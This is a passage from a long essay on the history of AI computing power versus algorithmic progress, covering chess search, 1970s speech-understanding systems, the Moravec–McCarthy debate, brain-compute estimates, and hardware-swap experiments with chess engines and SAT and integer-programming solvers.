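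Other savings depended on memory. Different sequences of moves often lead to the same position, and a program that stores its results can avoid searching that position again. Plaat and colleagues found that storing results cut the minimal tree for a nine-ply chess search by a factor of four. Their table had about two million entries, while the IBM 7090 had room for 32,768 words.

The 21,000-fold saving at six plies also overstates chess programmers' actual progress. According to Marsland, people had known since 1958 that such pruning was possible, and hardly anyone would have tried to search 1.8 billion positions on the computers of the time. The practical alternative was to discard unpromising moves without proving that they were worse, as Mac Hack did. That could save even more time, but the program might discard the best move.

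### Harpy and Hearsay

Understanding speech was a more practical task. In 1971 the US Defense Department's research agency began a five-year programme to build systems that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Its planners wanted the systems to misunderstand fewer than 10% of sentences, and allowed them about 300 million instructions for each second of speech. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues compared two of the systems, both from Carnegie-Mellon University, on the same tasks and test data.

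| | Sentences misunderstood | Instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Under 10% | About 300 million |
| Harpy | 5% | 28 million |
| Hearsay-II | 9%, or 26% with a harder grammar | 85 million |

Hearsay-II had separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar. Each posted its guesses on a shared "blackboard", where other modules could build on them or add alternatives. A scheduler selected which guess to pursue next. The design was flexible, but the program used a lot of computation to coordinate the modules while it processed a sentence.

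Harpy did most of that work in advance. It combined the grammar, the pronunciations and the rules for how words run together into a network of 15,000 nodes, in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. Recognising speech then meant finding the path that best matched the sound. Harpy moved through the recording once and kept only the paths whose scores were close to the best so far. This method, called beam search, typically had to check only about 3% of the nodes at each step. Harpy kept fewer paths when one was clearly ahead than when several looked equally good.

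Harpy borrowed from two earlier systems at the university, Hearsay-I and Dragon. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy reports that Dragon searched every path through its network. Dragon got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for Hearsay-I, but ran five to ten times more slowly. Harpy kept the network but did not search every path.

Building Harpy's network took 13 hours on a PDP-10, or about 94 billion instructions if the machine ran two million a second. This work was a bit like training compute today, except that people had written the knowledge and the computer only rearranged it. Harpy used 57 million fewer instructions than Hearsay-II for each second of speech, so it would have saved as many instructions as the build used after less than half an hour of speech. Any change to the vocabulary or grammar meant building the network again.

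The difference in accuracy is less certain than the difference in compute. Hearsay-II's 9% error rate was two mistakes in 22 sentences. Reddy reports a 16% error rate for it in another test with the simpler grammar, and says it ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

Erman and colleagues attributed Harpy's better accuracy to three main causes. Its efficient search could keep doubtful paths for longer, so it was less likely to discard the right one. It had better rules for the boundaries between words, which Hearsay-II could also have used. And its developers had debugged and tuned it much more thoroughly, partly because each test run took less computer time. Counting instructions per sentence can easily miss this last benefit of efficiency, which lets developers learn more from the same computer.

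Harpy needed about a tenth of the compute the planners had allowed. But it could recognise only sentences its grammar permitted, and its network grew quickly as the language became more complex. Reddy thought Harpy would be hard to extend to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

### What a faster machine adds

Suppose a program has time to examine N leaves, with b choices at each step. Its depth d satisfies b^d = N, so

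d = log N / log b

A machine k times as fast can examine kN leaves in the same time. The new depth is (log N + log k) / log b, and the gain is

extra depth = log k / log b

A full search in chess has 35 choices at each ply (b = 35), so a computer 1,000 times as fast adds log 1,000 / log 35 = 3 / 1.54, or about 2 plies. Ideal pruning reduces the effective number of choices to the square root of 35, or about 5.9, and the same speedup then adds about 4 plies.

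By contrast, switching from full search to ideal pruning takes a program that examines 1.8 billion leaves from 6 plies to almost 11. Full search would need a machine about 52 million times as fast to reach 11 plies. Pruning also doubles the number of plies that every later hardware improvement adds, so part of the gain comes from pruning and faster hardware combined.

Searching a few plies deeper is valuable in chess, as later engines showed. For many other tasks, though, a partial search is useless. If a proof takes 20 steps and the program can search only 12, a faster machine that lets it search 14 still won't find the proof.

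### The Lighthill report

The best-known attack on AI in the 1970s relied on this arithmetic. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to assess the field, and published his report in 1973. Lighthill thought AI had fallen well short of its promises, and gave the "combinatorial explosion" as a general reason. Programs that worked in small worlds would fail in larger ones, because the number of combinations they had to consider would grow exponentially. Where programs did well, he gave much of the credit to knowledge people had supplied about the particular problem.

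The council published replies along with the report. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended basic research in AI, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins argued that its main value was what it could teach us about human thought. John McCarthy, who had helped found the field, objected in a separate review that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Much of their work was an attempt to control it.

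McCarthy had a point, and alpha-beta was a good example. Lighthill was right that faster computers alone would not be enough for a program that searched blindly, but better methods could reduce the number of choices it had to consider. Wang had already reduced that number to almost nothing for the theorems in *Principia*, and three years after Lighthill's report, Harpy did well on a task with an enormous number of possible sentences.

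Their success depended on the structure of each task, however. Wang's rules could not send a proof in the wrong direction, alpha-beta relied on two opponents with opposite aims, and Harpy had a small artificial grammar. Nobody had found comparable structure for a robot in an ordinary room. If the robot had ten possible actions at each step and no good way to choose between them, a computer 1,000 times as fast would have let it plan only three steps further.

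## Were the computers of the 1970s already fast enough for AI?

In May 1976 Hans Moravec, a doctoral student at Stanford University, wrote an essay arguing that AI had disappointed mainly because its computers were about a million times too slow. He was trying to steer a robot cart with a television camera, and the laboratory's PDP-10 couldn't keep up. His adviser, John McCarthy, who had defended the field against Lighthill, read the essay and doubted its conclusion. McCarthy thought the computers they already had were fast enough, if somebody knew how to program them.

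### Moravec's case

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Evolution has produced intelligence several times. Octopuses, birds and mammals developed theirs separately, by trial and error, so it may be easier to build than people assume.
2. The animals closest to humans in intelligence have around a hundred billion neurons. Even seeing takes about a billion.
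3. A typical AI laboratory's computer has about a millionth of the power of a human nervous system.
4. With enough power, researchers could get crude methods working and improve them by experiment. Without it, they have to look for economical methods that may not exist.

Moravec used flight to illustrate the last step. Inventors struggled for years with engines that were too weak. With enough power, however, even "a shingle will fly", and engineers could refine the aerodynamics on aeroplanes that already flew.

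He calculated the factor of a million in two ways. The first was based on vision. He estimated that the human visual system applies about 1,000 simple operations, such as subtracting the local average brightness, to a million-point image ten times a second. That makes 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully written PDP-10 program needed 160 seconds for just one:

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

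Moravec then reduced this to about 100,000, because a computer might not need to apply every operation to every part of the picture.

Moravec's second method compared how quickly the brain and the computer could change state. Forty billion neurons that can each switch on or off a thousand times a second give 40 trillion bits a second. The PDP-10 could manage at most 27 million, so by this measure the brain was at least 1.5 million times as powerful. The method treats a neuron as a simple switch, an assumption Moravec admitted was open to challenge.

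He expected the price of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, so that a machine equal to the brain would cost a million dollars by 1986. That was far too optimistic. By his own later figures, 1 MIPS still cost $1,000 in 1990, so a million MIPS would have cost a billion dollars.

### McCarthy's reply

*Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976) claimed that 1970s computers, "well enough programmed", could achieve human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. It also claimed that the ideas of the time might fail even with a billion times the power, a thousand times more than Moravec wanted. Both claims can hold if AI was held back by a lack of understanding, which more computing power would not fix. The right program would then run on a PDP-10, so McCarthy was describing a very large hardware overhang.

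He also argued that the size of animal brains doesn't tell us what a machine needs. Animals have neurons because evolution could reach them, he wrote, and evolution can't reach every possible design. He called Moravec's statement that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known "simply false".

His best argument used Moravec's arithmetic. If vision takes 1,000 operations at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. The newer KL-10 model would take about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If he knew a brute-force method for vision, he could have shown it working slowly on a single picture.

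*Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978), a revision of the essay, keeps the statement about brute force but adds an example that partly answers McCarthy. The program for Moravec's cart took several minutes to process each image. He often needed tens of images to see whether a change had helped, so one test could take hours. Some promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, and he couldn't reasonably try them. He was short of what is now called research compute. A slow computer may be able to run the right program once, but finding that program can take hundreds of trials.

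McCarthy had partly conceded this, writing that "the shortest path to artificial intelligence" might well include the million-fold increase. The remaining disagreement was over whether a human-level program for the PDP-10 could exist at all. McCarthy offered no evidence that it could, and the claim is also hard to refute, since that would require proof that intelligence needs some minimum amount of computation.

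McCarthy never gave up the idea. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled him joking that AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins" rather than faster machines. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) still held that the computers of 30 years earlier had been fast enough. He added that whenever a program needs a lot of computation to match people, its designers don't understand how to do the task efficiently. Wang's theorem prover is a good example of how much computation such understanding can save. As a general rule, though, his claim lets McCarthy count every success of a fast computer as evidence for his view. The view still has supporters. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as claiming that human-level AI needs "ridiculously little compute".

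### From the retina to the brain

Moravec later based his estimate on the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and robot programs did similar work. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned in four steps:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image.
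2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a whole image takes 100 million.
3. The retina processes about ten images a second, which makes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The first three steps compare a piece of tissue with programs that do roughly the same job. The fourth assumes that the rest of the brain does as much computing per cubic centimetre as that tissue, and that programs could imitate it just as efficiently. Nobody had programs for planning a day or following a conversation that could test these assumptions.

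The estimate also depends on how size is measured. In the 1980s Moravec scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10 million MIPS, a tenth of the later figure. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is flat and highly specialised, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He counted signals between groups of cortical cells and got 10 billion MIPS. Moravec agreed that the retina was untypical. He thought it might do more computing for its volume than other tissue, because vision is so important and the retina must be thin, or less, because it must also be transparent.

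Moravec thought chess supported his estimate that the brain's power is equivalent to 100 million MIPS. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions to examine each one, or roughly 3 million MIPS. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, which varies enormously between tasks. He estimated that people do arithmetic at less than a millionth of a MIPS, so a computer with a hundred-trillionth of the brain's supposed power is enough to match them at it. If reasoning is like arithmetic in this way, McCarthy could have been right about the PDP-10. Moravec would answer that evolution has had far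 longer to make seeing and moving efficient than reasoning.

A later review reached an estimate close to Moravec's, which is about 10^14 operations per second in modern units. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second plausible, and 10^15 more likely than not to be enough. Carlsmith relied mainly on models of how neurons work and gave less weight to scaling up from the retina. He also stressed that such figures indicate how much computing power would be enough with the right software. They don't give the minimum, so they can't rule out McCarthy's undiscovered program.

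### Thirty years at one MIPS

According to Moravec, the computing power available to a single AI program barely changed between 1960 and 1990, although computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful.

| Period | Typical AI machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
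| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Cheap personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Laboratories bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. After 1990, prices had little further to fall, and the computers' speed began to double every year. It reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. *AI's Sudden Boil*, the caption to a later version of Moravec's chart, gives a figure of 1,000 MIPS for 2000.

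The flat line is a simplification, since speed probably rose about fourfold between SAINT's IBM 7090 and the 1-MIPS machines of 1990. Researchers in the 1970s also shared their PDP-10s, and Moravec thought each user got about a tenth of the machine, whereas a workstation in the 1980s served one person. These gains are still tiny beside a factor of 100,000, so researchers had three decades to advance AI through algorithms alone, if that was possible.

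The computers of the 1970s did achieve a good deal. Moravec wrote that by 1978 MIT's algebra system Mathlab was better in many ways than most people experienced in algebra and calculus. McCarthy's example was MYCIN, a 1974 program that diagnosed blood infections better than practising doctors within its narrow subject, though it had no concept of a patient or of death.

Better methods also helped with vision, where Moravec thought the lack of power was worst. In 1987 a van called VaMoRs, built by Ernst Dickmanns's group in Munich, drove itself along an empty stretch of motorway at up to 96 km/h. Most of the chips that picked out features in its camera images were Intel 8086s, according to Dyna-Vision (2021), a history of the project. Dyna-Vision reports that the group's rivals, who analysed each scene as if it were standing still, were at least ten times slower. The van's program kept a running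 estimate of its own motion and of the road, and used each new image only to correct that estimate. According to Dyna-Vision, this meant the program did not have to store earlier images, a great advantage with the memory of the time. Moravec puts the total computing power of such vans at about 10 MIPS, which is more than his flat line but very little for driving at that speed.

Robots in less orderly places made little progress. In 1979, Moravec's cart crossed a room, stopping after each metre to compute for about ten minutes. *Stanford Cart in 1979* reports that the trip took five hours and that the cart blundered every few tens of metres. Moravec recalled that throughout the 1980s mobile robots still couldn't cross a room reliably.

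### What moved after 1990

During the 1990s, computers began to read printed text well, take dictation and steer cars across the United States. In 1996, a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer, equivalent to nearly five years at 1 MIPS. A 1970s laboratory could perhaps have spared a machine for that long, but it would hardly have done so for an experiment that might fail.

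Speed explains only part of this. A computer 1,000 times as fast would have cut the computing time for the cart's five-hour trip to 18 seconds, but the same program would have made the same blunders. The extra power helped because Moravec could process more pictures and more points in each picture.

The method also changed in speech recognition. In 1992 Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. If it kept pace with the speaker, it used at most about four times as many instructions as Harpy had in 1976. Yet it recognised speech from almost any English speaker and had a vocabulary several times as large. The main difference was that Sphinx II learned its word patterns from hundreds of hours of recordings, whereas people had written Harpy's. Faster computers probably mattered more for that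 training than for recognising speech afterwards.

Moravec saw the same shift elsewhere. He wrote that finely handcrafted programs did best at 1 MIPS, but that at 100 MIPS programs had so many adjustable parameters that learning set them better than programmers could. Because computing power and methods changed together, we can't tell from the 1990s what either change would have done alone.

Common-sense reasoning improved much more slowly as computers got faster. McCarthy still called it the area in which AI was farthest from human level in 2007, when ordinary computers were thousands of times as fast as a PDP-10.

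### Other explanations for the long stall

Funding, computer memory and the number of researchers were also changing. American defence funding for AI was generous after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and fell sharply around the end of the Vietnam War. Some projects may have stalled for lack of money. The number of researchers grew, which should have helped if the field mainly lacked ideas, though many worked in small groups with little equipment.

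Memory can also grow without any increase in speed. Apple's first Macintosh, released in 1984, had an eighth of a megabyte of memory, and the last model with the same half-MIPS speed had four megabytes, 32 times as much. Some of the improvement in AI programs before 1990 may have come from having room for more knowledge.

Chess offers the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for publicity. In 1977 a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines. Chess programs played at beginners' level in 1956, and one beat the world champion in 1997. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, attributed this progress to "a handful of good ideas", better scoring, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the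 number of move sequences examined. Chess, which had fast computers, improved steadily while other fields stalled. However, chess was always likely to benefit from faster computers, since searching deeper reliably improves play.

The economist Robin Hanson generalized this objection. Moravec's examples were chess, vision, speech and handwriting, and Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to depend on processor speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by a lack of knowledge, and progress on those need not follow MIPS. Włodzisław Duch added the example of Japan's Fifth Generation project, which had promised machines that would perform enormous numbers of logical inferences per second but produced little.

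Hanson also asked what would happen if funders dismissed most researchers and gave the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's rough model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the same total budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries, since many depend on luck and so small a group might not have "enough lottery tickets". Moravec still believed that computing power determined the rate of progress under the conditions of the time, but in his model ideas are a second input that money spent on computers can't replace.

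### Why AI had so little power

In 1976 Moravec wrote that early AI researchers had worried that their machines were too small, but had stopped mentioning it, partly from wishful thinking and partly because AI might lose funding if it looked impractical. He also accused leading figures of snobbery, saying they wanted to discover laws of intelligence, as physicists discover laws of nature, and looked down on engineering.

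By 1998 Moravec considered this a minor cause and money the major one. Supercomputers went mostly to nuclear weapons laboratories and codebreakers. In the late 1970s the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as a PDP-10 and cost around $10 million. By Moravec's own estimate, even one of those would have been 1,000 to 10,000 times slower than he needed, so the field could not have bought a fast enough computer.

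Cheaper parallel machines were a disappointment. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways to run a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 small processors. The processors spent so long exchanging data that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work out of the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the computer on his desk.

### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, the machine learning researcher Richard Sutton (2019) turned a view much like Moravec's into advice about which methods to work on. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps at first but later holds them back. Eventually somebody overtakes them using search or learning, general methods that can use far more computation. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision.

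Sutton complained that most researchers work as if computing power were constant, in which case adding human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program. But for most AI research between 1960 and 1990, computing power was nearly constant, at about 1 MIPS. Writing rules by hand was a sensible response, even if researchers later relied on it too much.

His account of speech recognition oversimplifies the 1970s competition, though. He wrote that statistical methods using much more computation beat methods based on human knowledge, but Harpy beat Hearsay-II with less computation and used a grammar written by people. His description fits the following decades better.

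The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that human ingenuity had moved to a different part of the work. His main example was the convolutional network, then the standard method for labelling images. Its designers build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks wrote that a network that had to learn this would need many orders of magnitude more computation. People also choose the network's structure, plan its training and label its examples.

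Sutton's essay is consistent with this. He accepted convolution as one of the few ideas worth building in, and wrote that massive computation was effective once "a means was found" to use it. A thousand PDP-10s in 1976 would not have produced Sphinx II unless someone also knew how to train it. Brooks did not show that ingenuity could have made up for a lack of computation. The economist Brad DeLong (2025) accepts Sutton's reading of the past in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, but asks how far it extends, since some problems may not be enough like search and learning.

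The history of Go programs provides some evidence for both sides. In 2007 McCarthy called their weakness scandalous and thought they lacked the human skill of dividing a position into parts and analysing each separately. About ten years later, programs mastered the game by playing against themselves and searching on a huge scale, without their designers having to code that skill by hand. McCarthy was right that the programs of 2007 needed a new idea, but the idea that worked was a way to use far more computation.

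## What happens when new programs run on old computers and old programs on new ones?

Computing power and methods improved together in the 1990s, so their effects can't be separated from history alone, but they can be separated by experiment if the old program still runs. Chess is the best subject for such an experiment because the rules haven't changed, dozens of old chess programs (usually called engines) survive, and an experimenter can imitate a slower computer by letting an engine search fewer positions.

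### Kasparov's level on a desktop computer

When Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it had 30 processors running at 120 MHz and 480 chips designed only for chess. In 2020 a LessWrong user called hippke tested how much of that machinery a better program would have made unnecessary. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes the method:

1. Take Stockfish 8, one of the strongest engines of the traditional kind, which search many positions and score them by rules that people have written.
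2. Limit the number of positions it can search, to imitate slower and slower computers.
3. Play 10,000 games between the full-speed engine, its slowed versions and some older engines with known ratings.
4. Use published benchmarks to convert the number of positions into MIPS, and then into the year when a typical computer reached that speed.

At full speed, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3,400. Slowed to 68 MIPS, it fell to 2,850, Kasparov's level. Intel's 100 MHz 486-DX4, a desktop processor introduced in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS. With the right program, an ordinary desktop could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him. By hippke's estimate, the hardware overhang in chess was slightly more than ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

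The experiment slowed Stockfish down instead of running it on a real 486. The slowed engine had more memory than a 1994 computer would have had, which overstates its strength. On the other hand, nobody had adapted Stockfish to old processors, and doing so might have made it a few times faster. The comparison with Kasparov also treats ratings from games between engines as equivalent to ratings from games between people.

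A year later hippke repeated the work for *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish's speed on various processors instead of MIPS. In the new graph, Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's level on a home computer of 1997. The PC engines of the time didn't reach it until about 2006, so the gap is still roughly ten years.

The post's benchmarks would support an earlier date than 1997. Stockfish 8 searched 6,200 positions a second on a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995. The games behind the ratings averaged 22.5 seconds per move, enough time to search about 140,000 positions at that speed. The post gives a rating of 2,977 for a search of nearly the same size. But hippke warned that the speeds matched to years before 2000 could be wrong by a factor of a few, so 1994 and 1997 are both reasonable estimates.

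### Each doubling adds less

The follow-up also lists how much rating Stockfish 8 lost each time hippke halved its search. The losses vary considerably from step to step, so the table averages them over three doublings. The last column comes from a similar experiment with Houdini 3, a 2013 engine.

| Positions searched per move | Stockfish 8: points per doubling | Houdini 3: points per doubling |
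|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 to 32,000 | 271 | 242 |
| 32,000 to 260,000 | 105 | 157 |
| 260,000 to 2 million | 70 | 114 |
| 2 million to 17 million | 21 | 79 (first doubling only) |

Doubling compute helped Stockfish about 13 times as much in the smallest searches (top of the table) as in the largest (bottom). In alpha-beta search, depth grows only with the logarithm of compute, and here each extra ply also helped less than the one before. One likely reason is that a shallow search misses simple tactics, while two deep searches mostly find the same good moves and draw.

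Ken Thompson noticed something similar in the late 1970s with Belle, a chess computer he had helped build at Bell Labs. He played versions of Belle, searching three to nine plies deep, against each other in 20-game matches. In the range where most programs of the time played, doubling the speed added about 100 rating points, and searching one ply deeper added about 250. The gains began to shrink above a rating of 2,000.

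The curve flattens at different points for different engines, though. Houdini was still gaining 79 points from a doubling where Stockfish gained about 30. Developers test their engines mostly in very fast games, because detecting a small improvement takes thousands of games, and that may affect where each engine does best.

### Old engines on new machines

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked for the reverse experiment, running an old engine on a modern computer. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, hippke first considered Fritz, a famous 1990s engine, but its early versions couldn't communicate with modern testing software, so hippke chose Rebel 6.0, which could. Rebel was among the strongest engines from 1980 to 2005, and version 6.0 was rated 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium.

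On a modern computer, Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish. That is a clear result but a poor measurement, because a player who never scores could be 900 points weaker or 2,000. The Elo formula for the expected score of the weaker player is

score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where D is the difference in rating. A player 200 points behind should score 24%, and one 941 points behind about 0.4%, or one draw in every 113 games.

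In a later run on a rented server, hippke collected enough draws to estimate the gap. Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, drew 18 and won none, which gives a rating difference of 941 points, plus or minus 63. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 under those conditions, so Rebel's rating was about 2,689. Roughly 200 times as much compute had raised Rebel's rating by 274 points. The gap between Rebel on its Pentium and Stockfish on a modern machine was 1,215 points, so hardware accounts for 23% of it if the hardware is upgraded before the software.

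Reversing the order gives hardware a very different share. With a 200th of its usual search, Stockfish 8 would drop from 3,302 to about 2,860. Stockfish 13 is a better program, so it might be rated 2,950, though this is a guess because nobody has published that test. The new program would then have added 535 points on the old hardware, and the new hardware would have added the other 680, or 56% of the total.

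The same post compares two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart:

- Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as Stockfish 13, from 2021. The uncertainty was small, from 30 to 35 times.
- Over the same period, the speed of a good processor costing less than $1,000 rose from 10 million to 78 million positions a second, or about eightfold.
- Eight times the compute added 189 points to Stockfish 3.

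The total gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, which play each version against the last and tend to exaggerate differences. Hardware's share of the credit is therefore 50% by the first figure and 30% by the second. Hardware also supplied three of the five doublings of compute that Stockfish 3 needed to match its successor, or 60%. Its log-share of effective compute is lower, at 3/8 or 38%, because that measure adds the three doublings from hardware to the five that the better program was worth.

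These results are not fully consistent. If Stockfish 3 needs five doublings to close the gap, and each doubling helps less than the one before, the first three should close at least 60% of it. The 189 points and the two gaps probably come from games played under different conditions. All of hippke's games were fast, at 30 seconds or less. The 30–50% range is less certain than the 32-fold and eightfold figures it comes from.

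Other differences between the eras mattered little. Large databases of solved endgames add about 50 points, and more memory for stored positions adds only a few.

The Swedish Chess Computer Association accidentally provided another comparison. The engine ratings on its list rose steadily from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of normal progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* quotes the researcher Katja Grace, who attributes the jump to two changes that happened at the same time. The association moved some engines from a 1.2 GHz computer to a 2.4 GHz one with eight times the memory, and a much stronger engine, Rybka 3, took the lead. The average engine on the list gained 120 points. Other lists, which had kept their hardware, also jumped when Rybka arrived, but by roughly 120 points less. So the new computers probably contributed about 120 points of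 the jump in the top rating, and Rybka the rest.

### Christiano's two readings

Christiano used hippke's data to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. He chose Stockfish 8 because later versions score positions with a neural network and get some of their strength from the compute used to train it.

His first question was what it would take to win the 1995 championship. With modern software, a team could have won using about 50 times less compute than Fritz. With Fritz's software and modern hardware, it could have won while spending over 1,000 times less on compute. By this measure hardware has mattered more. In logarithms, it gets at least 64% of the credit:

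log 1,000 / (log 1,000 + log 50) = 3 / 4.7 = 64%

His second question was what it would take to play at the level of 2015. Software matters far more here, because the old programs basically can't reach that level with any amount of compute. Each doubling of compute improves Fritz less than the last, so it would soon need an absurd number of doublings.

Both readings are correct, and they use the same engines. They differ because the first concerns a level of play that old programs could reach and the second concerns one they couldn't. By hippke's estimate, compute also explains less of the progress over longer periods (about 50% over ten years but about 22% over 25), because an old engine gains less and less from extra hardware. A single percentage for chess therefore means little without the period, the standard of play, and the order in which the program and the computer change.

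The factor of 50 is probably more useful than any percentage for someone interested in a sudden lead in software, because it is roughly what a team in 1995 would have gained from 20 years of other people's programming.

### A contest between solvers

Fewer people have made such swaps outside chess. The most careful attempt used the satisfiability problem, or SAT. A SAT solver takes a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false, and must either find values that make it true or prove that none exist. Engineers use SAT solvers to check chip designs, for instance.

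Early solvers chose values one at a time and backtracked when they reached a contradiction. From the late 1990s, better solvers also learned from each contradiction. If such a solver finds that A and B can't both be true, it adds this as a new clause, jumps back to the choice that caused the contradiction, and never tries that combination again anywhere in the search.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, set up a contest between two teams. One had three solvers from 1996–2003 and a computer bought in 2019. The other had three solvers from 2016–2019 and a computer from 1999, with a 467 MHz Pentium III. Each solver had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The researchers also tested the old solvers on the old machine and the new solvers on the new one, which fills in the whole table:

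| Average number solved, out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

On old computers, new solvers solved 41 more problems than old solvers did. Moving the old solvers to new computers added 27, slightly less than the gain from new software. Changing both added 138, and about half of that gain appeared only when new solvers ran on new computers. Hardware's share of the total gain therefore depends on the order of the changes, and is about 20% if hardware changes first and 70% if it changes second.

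Each team solved 124 problems, counting every problem that at least one of its solvers managed. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair as long as "at least as much" is not taken to mean "much more."

Individual solvers varied far more than the averages suggest:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
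| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved three more problems and siege solved 56 more. MapleSat, which won a major competition in 2019, was the best of the six programs on the new computer, but on the old one it barely beat Grasp, a program 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, though they suspected that MapleSat's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. If they are right, some of what counts as algorithmic progress is adaptation to new machines and disappears when the program runs on an old one.

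The design probably understates what hardware can do. The researchers limited every solver to 512 MB of memory, although the newer computer had 128 GB, and avoided the enormous problems in recent competitions because the old machine couldn't have handled them. Old software was also hard to find. The researchers compared the search to "digging through a burnt library", and the source code of the solver siege seems to be lost.

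### Linear and integer programming

Linear programming finds the best way to divide limited resources when costs and limits are simple sums, as when a refinery decides how much of each fuel to make. Integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. This makes the problem much harder, since there may be no better method than searching through combinations.

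Much of the progress in integer programming has come from ways to avoid that search. One way is to add a constraint called a cutting plane. Suppose x and y must be whole numbers, 2x + 2y can be at most 3, and the aim is to make x + y as large as possible. Without the whole-number rule, the largest possible x + y is 1.5. But the sum of two whole numbers is a whole number, so the solver can add the constraint that x + y is at most 1. This rules out 1.5 without ruling out any whole-number solution, and the solver doesn't need to search.

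Large problems may have far too many such constraints to write down, so the solver generates only those that its current answer breaks. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) gives an example with ten billion variables where this technology can prove that a solution satisfies more than 2^100,000 constraints and is the best possible.

Solvers are commercial products with dated releases, so researchers can run successive versions on the same computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on a set of 1,892 problems, a total gain of nearly 700,000-fold. The true gain may be larger, because the tests stopped any solver that took too long, which made the early ones look faster than they were.

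*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a similar software gain, a factor of 780,000 between 1991 and 2015, and a hardware gain of about 570,000 between 1993 and 2015. Their product is a speedup of about 450 billion, to which each contributes almost exactly half on a logarithmic scale. The hardware figure is generous because it matches the growth in speed of the world's fastest supercomputer, from about 60 billion FLOP per second to 34 quadrillion. Someone running a solver on an office computer gained much less from hardware, so software's share of their speedup was well over half.

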